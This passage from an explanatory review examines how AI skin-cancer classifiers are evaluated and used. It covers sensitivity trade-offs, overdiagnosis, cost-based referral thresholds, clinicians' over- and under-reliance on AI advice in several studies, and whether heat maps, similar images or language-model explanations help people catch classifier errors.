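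The choice can change a classifier's reported accuracy considerably. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 lesions and flags 95 of 100 cancers, 60 of 100 actinic keratoses and 160 of 800 harmless lesions.

| | Actinic keratosis counts as a target | Actinic keratosis counts as harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 155 of 200 (77.5%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| Specificity | 640 of 800 (80%) | 680 of 900 (75.6%) |

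The tool's answer for each patient is the same in both columns. A hospital that compared one company's 95% with another's 77.5% could easily buy the worse product.

DERM's own figures change much less when precancers are included. The data from McLauchlan and colleagues include 9,643 cancers and 2,651 precancerous lesions. DERM's sensitivity was 96.9% for melanoma, 98.1% for squamous cell carcinoma, 97.9% for basal cell carcinoma and 94.6% for precancerous lesions. Weighted by the number of lesions, the combined sensitivity is 97.8% for cancers alone and 97.1% with precancers. The misses rise from about 217 to about 360. The additional 143 are precancers, most of which would never have become invasive, but a combined sensitivity gives a missed actinic keratosis the same weight as a missed melanoma.

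### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a false alarm, it counts as a correct answer for the classifier, because the pathologist confirms the diagnosis. Schreieder and colleagues note that not all early melanomas threaten survival, and that experts still debate how much early detection reduces melanoma deaths.

Suppose a clinic finds 10 melanomas a year, starts using a classifier, and then finds 14. If the four extra tumours would have spread, the classifier may have saved lives. If they would never have spread, four people had a cancer diagnosis, surgery and years of check-ups without benefit. The pathology reports could look the same in both cases, so neither the patients nor their doctors could tell the difference. Researchers can detect overdiagnosis only by comparing groups over many years to see whether extra diagnoses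 lead to fewer advanced cancers and deaths.

After Germany introduced skin cancer screening in 2008, the share of melanomas in the Regensburg laboratory that were still in situ rose from about 19% to 26%. These figures can't show whether doctors caught dangerous tumours earlier or found more tumours that would never have spread.

HealthDay's *Adding 3D total body photography to usual care* (2025) describes an Australian trial of 314 people at high risk of melanoma. About half received 3D total-body photography and dermoscopic imaging every six months, on top of their usual care. They had more lesions removed than the others, but Malik, who reported on the same trial for the medical publisher EMJ, writes that the effect on melanoma detection remains unclear. The trial tested photography with remote specialists rather than a classifier, but a classifier that examined the whole body could also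 draw attention to more lesions.

MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reports on a larger Dutch trial that tested AI directly, randomly assigning just over 19,000 adults to free use of the SkinVision app for a year or to no app. About 3.9% of those with the app had healthcare visits for benign lesions, compared with 2.6% of those without it, or 13 more people per 1,000. Skin cancer was diagnosed in 2.66% of the app group and 2.27% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and melanoma was no more common in the app group.

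The trial counted visits rather than biopsies, and one year is too short to show whether the app prevented any deaths. People without the app may also have been unusually willing to see a doctor, because they had volunteered for a study of skin cancer. Still, the result shows that a tool can create extra work without measurably increasing the number of cancers found.

### Turning costs into a threshold

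If someone can put a relative value on the two kinds of error, the right threshold follows. Let *p* be the probability that a lesion is cancer, *C*<sub>FP</sub> the cost of flagging a harmless lesion (a false positive) and *C*<sub>FN</sub> the cost of clearing a cancer (a false negative). Flagging the lesion is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>. Clearing it has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is the better choice when

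$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

If a missed cancer and a false alarm were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. The more harmful a missed cancer is by comparison, the lower the threshold should be.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the relative harms implied by a threshold. Micocci, Borsci and colleagues (2021) explain in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* that UK family doctors should make an urgent referral when the chance of cancer is 3% or higher. A 3% threshold implies that one missed cancer is as bad as about 32 unnecessary referrals (0.97 / 0.03).

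In 2019/20, 6.5% of urgent skin referrals turned out to be melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma. The 3% threshold applies to the least suspicious patient who still qualifies for referral, and most of the others have a higher risk, so the average should be above 3%. The 6.5% figure therefore doesn't mean that doctors were applying a stricter threshold.

Suppose 1,000 people each show a family doctor one lesion, and a well-calibrated classifier gives 800 of them a 0.5% chance of cancer, 150 a 4% chance and 50 a 40% chance. In total, 30 of the 1,000 people have cancer. The table compares referral thresholds of 3% and 10%, counting each missed cancer as equal to 32 unnecessary referrals.

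| | Refer at 3% or above | Refer at 10% or above |
|---|---|---|
| People referred | 200 | 50 |
| People with cancer who are referred | 26 | 20 |
| People referred unnecessarily | 174 | 30 |
| People with cancer who are missed | 4 | 10 |
| Total cost, in unnecessary referrals | 302 | 350 |

The lower threshold finds six more cancers but adds 144 unnecessary referrals, or 24 for each cancer. That is worthwhile if a missed cancer is as bad as 32 unnecessary referrals. Referring the other 800 people would find the last four cancers but add 199 unnecessary referrals for each, so it would not be worthwhile.

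Which threshold is better depends on how many unnecessary referrals a missed cancer is judged to equal. Marchetti and colleagues give the example of a 5% threshold for biopsy, which equates one missed melanoma with 19 unnecessary biopsies. If the family doctors in the table valued a missed cancer at 19 unnecessary referrals, the totals would be 250 and 220, and the 10% threshold would be better. Petty and colleagues cite an estimate that the money saved by diagnosing one melanoma early pays for 170 benign biopsies, which implies a much lower threshold of about 0.6%.

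Experts don't agree on one value either. Medical Xpress (2023) describes a study in which ten experts each chose the melanoma probability at which they would remove a lesion. The researchers plotted the median and the lowest answer as separate lines.

Dermatologists in the New York study said that, after seeing ADAE's scores, they would now leave 175 of the 603 lesions without a biopsy. That would have spared patients 171 biopsies of lesions that weren't melanoma but left four invasive melanomas without an immediate biopsy, or about 43 avoided biopsies for each melanoma. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma as bad as 32 biopsies would gain slightly, while one that considers it as bad as 170 should biopsy every lesion.

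Four melanomas are too few to give a precise ratio, and two of the four would still have had short-term monitoring or another test. The dermatologists also knew that every lesion would be biopsied whatever they said, so they may have been bolder than they would be in practice.

A single threshold for all diseases is also a compromise. Missing an actinic keratosis does far less harm than missing a melanoma, so it makes sense to flag a lesion with a 3% chance of melanoma but not one with a 3% chance of actinic keratosis. Earnshaw and colleagues note that DERM can be adjusted to each NHS trust's attitude to risk, so a "benign" result could mean a lower risk of cancer at one hospital than at another. A doctor who moves between them would need to know each hospital's setting.

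### Good diagnoses, worse decisions

A classifier can diagnose lesions as well as specialists do and still give worse advice about managing them. *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence for the diagnosis* (Menzies, Sinz and colleagues, 2023) tested both abilities at two specialist centres in Australia and Austria. Clinicians used a phone with a simple optical attachment to run two AI algorithms. One was new and had seven diagnostic categories, and the other had already done well in an online study of doctors reading images.

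The first part of the trial covered 172 suspicious pigmented lesions that doctors were about to remove or biopsy. The new algorithm correctly diagnosed 74% of them, specialists 73% and trainees 52%. The older algorithm was correct for 61%, although it had outperformed experts in the earlier online study.

The new algorithm and the specialists scored nearly the same but made different mistakes. *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* (Matin and Dinnes, 2023) breaks the results down by disease. The algorithm recognised 64 of the 73 moles and the specialists 54, but the algorithm recognised only 28 of the 55 melanomas and the specialists 34. Simple accuracy counts every lesion equally, so the algorithm's ten extra moles outweigh the six extra melanomas it missed. However, these are errors in naming the disease, and a melanoma that the algorithm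 called a basal cell carcinoma would still have been removed.

The second part tested decisions on 5,696 pigmented lesions from 66 high-risk patients. Only 18 of the lesions were malignant. The researchers converted the algorithms' outputs into advice to dismiss the lesion, monitor it for three months, or biopsy it. The best version of the new algorithm made the right decision 0.4 or 0.5 percentage points less often than specialists, depending on how the researchers scored monitoring.

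Half a percentage point amounts to about 28 lesions, or nearly one for every two patients. Harald Kittler, one of the researchers, says in MedUni Vienna's *Skin cancer diagnoses using AI* that the AI tends to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because a tool that dismissed every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time.

Whether the AI beat the trainees also depended on how the researchers scored monitoring. When they counted monitoring as dismissal, the AI did 0.4 points worse than the trainees. When they counted monitoring a malignant lesion as a biopsy, the AI did 0.4 points better. The second method is reasonable if patients reliably return after three months. If many don't, monitoring a melanoma is closer to dismissing it.

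### Why "benign" needs more proof than "malignant"

Under the 3% rule, a doctor should refer a patient with a "malignant" result if at least 3 in 100 patients with that result have cancer, even if the result is wrong for the other 97. The doctor can send a patient with a "benign" result home only if fewer than 3 in 100 patients with that result have cancer.

Whether it meets that standard depends on how suspicious the lesion was to begin with. If a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, Bayes' rule implies that a "benign" result lowers a doctor's estimate of the chance of cancer from 10% to 1.4%, and the patient can reasonably go home with advice to watch for changes. If the doctor's estimate was 30%, the same result lowers it only to 5%, and the doctor should still refer. A "malignant" result justifies a referral even when it raises the estimate only from 1% to 4%.

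These calculations assume that the classifier is equally accurate on worrying and ordinary lesions, but DERM cleared a far smaller share of harmless lesions when dermatologists had been worried enough to biopsy them.

A "malignant" result leads to more tests, which can correct a mistake before the patient loses any skin. *Effect of Reflectance Confocal Microscopy for Suspect Lesions on Diagnostic Accuracy* describes a randomised trial of a laser microscope that shows the cells of living skin. The trial included 3,165 patients with suspicious lesions. With standard care, doctors removed 1,556 lesions and found 294 melanomas. With the microscope as an extra check, they removed 836 and found 278. The number of lesions removed per melanoma fell from 5.3 to 3.0, and the difference of 16 melanomas could be due to chance.

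A "benign" result usually ends testing, so a mistake may go unnoticed, as happens when an automated system discharges a patient whose cancer it missed. A doctor can therefore accept a "malignant" result from a mediocre tool as a reason to look again, but not as a reason for major surgery. Before accepting a "benign" result from the same tool, the doctor needs good evidence that it rarely misses cancers in similar patients, and the patient needs an easy way to be seen again if the lesion changes.

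## Do clinicians follow the AI too much or too little?

Clinicians make both mistakes. In one large experiment, dermatologists ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. In another, family doctors gave up correct decisions when a tool contradicted them.

### Measuring reliance

Küper asked 223 dermatologists, who had 15 years' experience on average, to rate 24 lesions from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, they saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The AI was simulated and set to be right on 19 of the 24 lesions. The dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

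The simplest measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far someone moves towards the advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A dermatologist who starts with a rating of 30, sees the AI's rating of 80 and ends at 40 has moved 10 of a possible 50 points, a weight of 0.2. Ignoring the advice gives a weight of 0, and adopting it fully gives 1. The weight doesn't show whether changing the rating was a good idea.

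Two other measures take account of who was right. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep against wrong advice. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would score 100% on both. Küper's 5,352 decisions break down like this:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions |
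|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 |

When the AI's advice was right, the dermatologists corrected 139 of their 1,384 initially wrong answers, so their relative AI reliance was 10%. When the advice was wrong, they kept 487 of their 569 initially right answers, so their relative self-reliance was 86%. Küper calls the 139 corrections "beneficial overreliance". This label is confusing because other researchers use "over-reliance" only for accepting wrong advice, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) does.

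Dermatologists changed 142 answers from wrong to right and 88 from right to wrong. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9% (63% and 65% in the published text). They would have scored 79% if they had always copied the AI. They mostly erred by following it too little, passing up 1,245 corrections and adopting 82 of its mistakes.

### How the scoring affects the result

Küper counted an answer as correct only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or 40 or lower for a benign one. Answers in between counted as wrong for both kinds of lesion, which lowers the accuracy figures.

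These cut-offs also distort the two reliance scores. Suppose a lesion is malignant and the AI rates it 80. A dermatologist who goes from 30 to 60 has moved 60% of the way towards the AI's rating, but this doesn't count as a correction. If the AI wrongly rates the lesion 20, a dermatologist who goes from 65 to 60 has moved only 11% of the way, yet counts as misled. The cut-offs can also exaggerate corrections, because a move from 58 to 62 counts as one.

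The cut-offs may explain an odd feature of the table. Wrong advice overturned 14% of right answers, while right advice overturned only 10% of wrong ones, which makes the dermatologists look worse than chance at judging the advice. The images with wrong advice also happened to be harder. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists got 51% of them right, compared with 67% of the others.

The weight of advice doesn't depend on the cut-offs. It averaged about 0.1 whether the advice was right or wrong, and was very slightly higher when it was right. The scoring may have changed the exact percentages, but these dermatologists changed their judgments very little in response to the advice.

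Participants who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of both its right and wrong advice, so greater trust alone wouldn't have improved their calibration. Küper reports that trust explained 24% of the variation in relative AI reliance, but the test statistic implies only about 6%. The 24% is probably the correlation of 0.24, which should have been squared to get the share of variation explained.

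### Does the format of the advice matter?

Tschandl and colleagues found a much larger benefit. They recruited 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and dermatology trainees, to sort dermoscopic images into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when the help was a neural network's probability for each diagnosis.

Two other formats, a single probability that the lesion was malignant and a set of similar images with known diagnoses, brought no improvement. The images took 16.5 seconds to use, compared with about 5 for the probabilities. People increasingly ignored the images as the test went on, which Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, in *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, attribute to the mental effort they required.

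The malignancy score failed because it could not distinguish all seven diagnoses. Three counted as malignant and four as benign, so even a perfect score would have left three or four options open. If this explanation is right, the same kind of score should help people who only have to decide whether a lesion is benign or malignant.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, a German study by Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), twelve dermatologists each classified 100 images as melanoma or mole. They later classified the same images again, this time with a classifier's prediction and its confidence as a percentage. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%.

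Küper's dermatologists also chose between benign and malignant with the help of a score, so the format can't explain why they gained so little. The two studies are alike in other ways too:

| | Küper | Maron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 64% | 65% |
| Accuracy of the tool | 79% | 82% |
| Doctor wrong, tool right | 26% of cases | 27% of cases |
| Doctor right, tool wrong | 11% of cases | 10% of cases |
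| Relative AI reliance | 10% | 46% |
| Relative self-reliance | 86% | 61% |
| Accuracy with help | 65% | 74% |

The dermatologists in the two studies had almost the same opportunities to gain and lose from the advice, but those in the smaller study followed it far more often. Differences in recruitment may explain part of this. Küper recruited mainly through a mass email to members of a professional association. Maron and colleagues invited people who had worked with the lead investigator before, and all 12 became co-authors. Dermatologists recruited this way may be unusually willing to follow a classifier's advice.

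The advice was also more informative in the smaller study, where the classifier's confidence averaged 72% when it was right and 35% when it was wrong. The dermatologists switched more often when its confidence was high. In Küper's study, the simulated AI's advice conveyed the same certainty whether it was right or wrong. The smaller study also gave participants their results halfway through, after which they switched in 49% of disagreements, up from 38%. The design can't separate these influences, and with 12 participants the reliance scores are imprecise.

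Even the willing dermatologists were poor at telling good advice from bad. They changed 46% of their wrong answers when the classifier was right and 39% of their right answers when it was wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their accuracy improved mainly because the classifier was right in nearly three-quarters of the cases where it disagreed with them.

### When the advice is wrong

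Tschandl and colleagues tested the effect of faulty advice by altering some of the network's probabilities for seven diagnoses. When the correct diagnosis had the highest probability, they swapped the numbers so that a random wrong diagnosis ranked first. Among 155 participants, the median change was a gain of 9.5% with normal advice and a loss of 6.3% with falsified advice. Every experience group did worse with falsified advice than with no advice.

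A real classifier's mistakes are often plausible, such as calling a melanoma a mole, so they may be harder to spot than random wrong diagnoses. Real errors could therefore mislead people more often than this test suggests.

Family doctors were especially vulnerable in the UK pilot by Micocci and colleagues. Fifty of them assessed ten lesions from a photograph and a short patient history, before and after seeing a fictitious AI's output. The output was correct for eight lesions. Correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8% on the five of these that the researchers considered easy, and from 37.5% to 54% on the three harder ones.

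The output was wrong for the other two lesions, and correct diagnoses fell from 46% to 22%. The more dangerous error was a cancer labelled benign. Before seeing the label, 38 of the 50 doctors chose the right management plan. Only 23 did afterwards, so at most 61% of those who had been right kept their decision. Their confidence didn't fall, so they would have had little reason to seek another opinion.

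When the AI made the opposite error and labelled a benign lesion malignant, the number of correct plans fell from 16 to 2. Following the AI here is partly defensible, even though the drop looks like severe over-reliance, because under the UK's 3% rule a "malignant" result can justify a referral even if it is probably wrong. Reliance scores that treat every error alike do not reflect this difference.

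Dermatologists say they are more likely to follow AI when it calls a lesion malignant than when it calls one benign. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026) cites a survey in which 76% said they would be more likely to biopsy an apparently benign lesion if AI called it malignant. When AI called a suspicious lesion benign, 73% said they would be no less likely to biopsy it. In the German study, 72% of the dermatologists' switches were from benign to malignant. On their own, however, they had mistaken more melanomas for moles than moles for melanomas, so they had more occasions to switch in that direction.

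The UK pilot probably overstates how often family doctors would follow bad advice. Its participants learned only afterwards that some of the output was wrong, and three-quarters of them had been in practice for less than five years. The pilot included only one lesion for each type of error. Three of the nine authors worked for Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, although the finding does not favour such tools.

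### Experience and confidence

Less experienced clinicians follow AI more and usually gain more from it. In the seven-diagnosis experiment, the least experienced clinicians changed 26% of their answers and the most experienced changed 15%. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern when 41 clinicians used PanDerm's probabilities for the same seven categories. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points among the least competent, 12 in the middle group and 6 among the most competent.

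Novices can gain more from the AI without being better at judging its advice. A tool that is right 80% of the time corrects more mistakes for someone who is right half the time than for someone who is right three-quarters of the time, even if both follow it equally often. In Küper's study, accuracy rose by only about one point, both among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and among those with more. The more experienced group trusted the AI less, accepted less of its right advice and resisted more of its wrong advice.

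Confidence sometimes mattered more than experience. When the network disagreed with the most experienced participants in the seven-diagnosis experiment, they switched 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% if they weren't. The advice improved their results by 13.4 points on lesions they were unsure about, but didn't help when they were confident. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that experts who feel confident should ignore the AI or not use it at all.

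The evidence for that rule is thin. Only 15 participants had more than ten years' experience, and the result for confident answers is compatible with anything from a 7-point loss to a 5-point gain. The researchers also inferred confidence from how quickly people answered. A second opinion could be most valuable on the rare melanoma that an expert confidently dismisses, and an average over many easy lesions would hide that benefit.

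The rule also depends on confidence being a good guide to accuracy. Among the 12 German dermatologists, confidence before seeing the advice averaged 67% when they were right and 61% when they were wrong. With such a small difference, skipping the second opinion whenever they felt sure would be risky. Küper found that confident dermatologists were more often right, but did not show that confidence was reliable enough for deciding when to ignore the tool.

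How much the advice helps also depends on the type of lesion. In the seven-diagnosis experiment, it helped most in the category that combines actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease, where accuracy rose by 31.5 points. An expert who ignores the tool when diagnosing moles may still have good reason to consult it about scaly patches like these.

### How an average gain hides both errors

The change in accuracy depends on how often the tool can help or mislead, and on how often the clinician follows it in each case:

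$$\text{change} = a \times \text{RAIR} - b \times (1 - \text{RSR})$$

Here *a* is the share of cases where only the tool is right, *b* is the share where only the clinician is right, and RAIR and RSR are relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. The formula leaves out the few people who change their answer after the tool agrees with them. It gives 27 × 0.46 − 10 × 0.39 for the German study, a gain of about 8.5 points. Per 100 images, the dermatologists corrected about 12 wrong answers, changed about 4 right answers to wrong ones, and kept about 15 wrong answers when the tool was right.

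Doctors can follow an AI tool to very different degrees and still gain the same accuracy from it. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 64 of 100 lesions right. The tool is right on 26 of the 36 lesions the doctor got wrong, and wrong on 10 of the 64 the doctor got right.

| How the doctor uses the tool | Mistakes corrected (of 26) | Right answers spoiled (of 10) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautiously | 10 | 1 | 9 |
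| Readily | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Always follows it | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 26 | 0 | 26 |

A study that reported only accuracy couldn't distinguish the cautious doctor from the one who readily follows the AI. But the doctor who readily follows it changes six correct answers to wrong ones, and some of those cases could be melanomas that the doctor had initially recognised.

The two doctors would also fare differently if the tool got worse, perhaps because the clinic bought a new camera. Suppose the tool now corrects only 15 of each doctor's mistakes and contradicts 21 of their right answers. If both doctors kept their habits, the cautious one would still gain about 4 correct answers per 100, while the one who readily follows the tool would lose about 4.

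*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people's results with the best anyone could achieve by combining their own judgement with the AI's advice, which is a better standard than the average gain. In Küper's study, at least one of the dermatologist and the AI was right in 90% of cases, but reaching 90% would require always knowing which to believe. Always following the AI would give 79%, so the best achievable result lies between 79% and 90%. The dermatologists were right in 65% of cases, well below that range.

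The main pooled estimate is also an average. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) combined ten studies of clinicians with and without AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. In a clinic where 120 of 1,000 lesions are cancers, that would mean seven or eight more cancers found and about 40 fewer false alarms. The average would be the same whether clinicians found eight more cancers and lost none, or found 20 and lost 12 they had already recognised.

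All groups improved on average with AI. Clinicians outside dermatology gained the most. Their sensitivity rose from 66.3% to 79.3% and their specificity from 70.1% to 80.9%, close to the levels of unaided dermatologists. Most of the studies were experiments with images, and in most of them the same people answered first without AI and then with it, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look.

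Clinicians who accept some of an AI's advice and reject the rest may still be no more accurate than the AI alone. With PanDerm's help, the 41 clinicians' accuracy rose from 69% to 80%, but PanDerm alone scored 81%. Tschandl and colleagues' participants reached 77.0% with help, about the same as the network alone. Accuracy clearly exceeded the network's only when the researchers combined its probabilities with many people's answers, which gave 81.0%.

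In a second PanDerm study, 37 clinicians diagnosed photographs covering 128 skin conditions, and graders scored each leading diagnosis from 1 to 4. The clinicians' average score rose from 2.83 to 3.08 with PanDerm's help, but PanDerm alone scored 3.6, so they closed only about a third of the gap. Clinicians with general medical training changed 28.6% of their diagnoses, while the dermatology group changed 12.9%.

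Yan and colleagues describe this selective use of advice as a balanced approach that preserves doctors' autonomy. But on average, these clinicians would have scored higher if they had followed all of it. This might not hold in a clinic, where doctors can examine the patient.

### Results with patients

Few studies have tested whether clinicians follow the AI too much or too little when they see patients in person. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues searched for studies up to July 2025 and found only one prospective melanoma study that reported the sensitivity and specificity of dermatologists working with AI. That 2023 study, by Winkler and colleagues, had 22 dermatologists assess 228 lesions.

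| | Melanomas caught | Other lesions cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 84.2% | 72.1% |
| AI alone | 81.6% | 88.9% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 91.9% | 83.7% |

The dermatologists caught more melanomas with the AI than they or the AI did alone, which suggests that they sometimes knew when to overrule it. However, only 38 of the lesions were melanomas, so they caught only about three more with the AI than without it.

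A randomised trial in South Korea avoids the second-look problem. Krakowski and colleagues report that Han and colleagues assigned 576 patients with suspected skin cancer to be examined by one of eight trainee doctors, with or without AI. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, non-expert doctors were right in 53.9% of cases with AI and 43.8% without. The trial didn't allow dermoscopy, so the benefit may be smaller for doctors who use it.

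Tschandl and colleagues also asked 11 doctors to reconsider lesions they had already seen in person and had removed. The doctors didn't know the patients had been their own. With AI advice, they changed the plan from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions on benign lesions, with no increase in cancers left for monitoring. But no comparison group reconsidered the cases without AI, so the change may not be due to the advice.

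### What clinicians say they use it for

Many experienced clinicians don't use AI to make their decisions. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, between October 2023 and February 2024. Melanographers are technicians who photograph and screen skin. Of the 30 clinicians, 25 had used AI tools in practice or research.

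Some clinicians treated AI as one piece of evidence to weigh against the patient's history and the feel of the lesion. Others ran it after deciding, to check their work. "I quite like it when AI agrees with me," one melanographer said. To a lesser extent, clinicians used it as a second opinion on lesions that still puzzled them, though one dermatologist would cut out a worrying lesion even if AI classified it as benign.

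Someone who consults a tool mainly for confirmation will rarely change an answer, which may help explain the 10% in Küper's study. Confirmation can also do harm that reliance scores don't measure. When the German dermatologists and the classifier were both wrong, the dermatologists kept their answers almost every time, and their average confidence rose from 62% to 70%. A doctor who has grown more confident in a wrong diagnosis might be slower to reconsider it if the patient came back.

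Several of the clinicians interviewed worried more about beginners, who might use AI as an expert guide and never develop their own judgement. One melanographer said she had relied on it most when she was new. A dermatologist had expected AI to help novices most, but came to think that users need considerable expertise to know when to ignore it.

The experiments support only part of this view. Novices followed more of the advice, but their average accuracy also improved the most, and falsified advice misled experts too. The interviews can't show whether beginners who use AI learn more slowly, because Partridge and colleagues didn't test anyone's skill over time.

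One family doctor's team examines every patient with a dermatoscope before running any AI analysis, so that the output can't influence the first assessment. If the team also wrote that assessment down, it could later calculate how often its doctors changed a wrong assessment to a right one after seeing the AI's output, and how often they did the reverse.

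## Do explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes?

Most of the clinicians in these experiments saw only a diagnosis or a probability, so they could check the advice only by looking at the lesion again. Many developers add an explanation, such as a heat map or a few lines of text, hoping that users will recognise a wrong diagnosis by its poor reasons. In the main experiments with skin images, explanations often made people trust the AI more or follow its advice more frequently. There is much less evidence that they helped people reject its mistakes.

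### What each kind of explanation shows

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the classifier's answer. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable AI for skin cancer. The most common technique was Grad-CAM. It uses the last layers of the network, which hold a stack of coarse grids. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM works out how much the score for the chosen diagnosis would rise if a pattern were slightly stronger, and uses the answers as weights:

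$$H_{ij} = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Bigr), \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here *A<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>* is the strength of pattern *k* in one cell of the grid, *H<sub>ij</sub>* is the heat in that cell, *s* is the diagnosis score and *N* is the number of cells. The tool then enlarges the grid and lays the colours over the photograph.

A heat map can reveal that a classifier is responding to a ruler or to ink. But it shows only where the classifier found something, not what it found. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) calls this the interpretability gap. Suppose the map for a "melanoma" result highlights the lower left of a lesion. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the classifier used it, although it may have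 used something else in the same area. Because the dermatologist supplies the reason, they could also supply one for a wrong diagnosis.

Image retrieval shows the user similar lesions with known diagnoses. The tool finds them among the training images by comparing the network's features, much as a familiarity score does. If the nearest matches are a mixture of melanomas and moles, the user learns that the case is a close call. However, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed only matches with the same label as the prediction, which removes this warning. A mole that the classifier took for a melanoma would appear beside three melanomas. (In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, similar images didn't improve accuracy at all.)

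Some tools name the features they detect, in the terms dermatologists use. To build one, Chanda and colleagues had 14 dermatologists mark features such as grey patterns, white lines and black dots near the edge in 3,611 images of biopsied moles and melanomas. Their network learned to detect these features and diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two typical of melanoma. The screen lists the features and outlines them on the image, so a dermatologist can check whether an outlined area is grey. Because the features determine the diagnosis, a wrong feature is a reason to doubt the diagnosis.

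This design limits the classifier to patterns that dermatologists have names for, and it also reproduces their labeling habits. One dermatologist had marked most of the moles as "melanoma simulator", and this became the tool's most common explanation for moles, though many of the clinicians who tested it disagreed. Clinicians also disagree with each other. The features that two clinicians chose for the same image overlapped by 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about the same as the overlap between a clinician and the AI. A dermatologist who can't see a listed feature therefore can't be sure that the tool is wrong.

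Text from a language model is the easiest explanation to read, but it may have no connection to how the classifier reached its answer. Xu and colleagues gave each photograph and the classifier's label to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, with instructions to explain the diagnosis in short bullet points. Explanations for lay readers had to follow the ABCDE checklist, skip any criterion without visual evidence and list only criteria GPT-4V was certain of. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's calculations, and the instructions gave it no way to disagree with the label, so its explanations supported the label whether it was right or wrong.

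GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were faint or ambiguous. When the classifier mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation described the mole as asymmetric. Atypical moles are often asymmetric too, so the description could be accurate and still support the wrong diagnosis.

### When a convincing explanation is evidence

A convincing explanation is a reason to trust a prediction only if right predictions get convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. In odds,

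$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{convincing})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{convincing} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a classifier is right on 10 of every 12 lesions (odds of 5 to 1), and 90% of its right predictions come with a convincing explanation. If 90% of its wrong predictions also come with one, the odds stay at 5 to 1 and the explanation doesn't help the user spot mistakes. If only 30% of its wrong predictions come with one, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 15 to 1, or a 94% chance of being right. An unconvincing explanation lowers the chance to 42%, so the user has reason to look again.

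If a language model can write a plausible case for any label, its explanations are nearly useless for catching mistakes. Named features could be more useful, provided that they look wrong to a dermatologist when the diagnosis is wrong. Three dermatologists rated the explanations that Xu and colleagues used. The published examples include good explanations of wrong predictions and poor explanations of right ones, both in text and in heat maps and similar images.

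### Lay people and language-model text

Xu and colleagues tested these explanations on 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The figures here come from the December 2025 preprint.

The lay people took a short lesson on melanoma and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a mole. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see the classifier's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images or text. They chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on ten and wrong on two. About half of the participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice, while the others saw the advice first. Among those who answered first, accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points after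 they saw the advice.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

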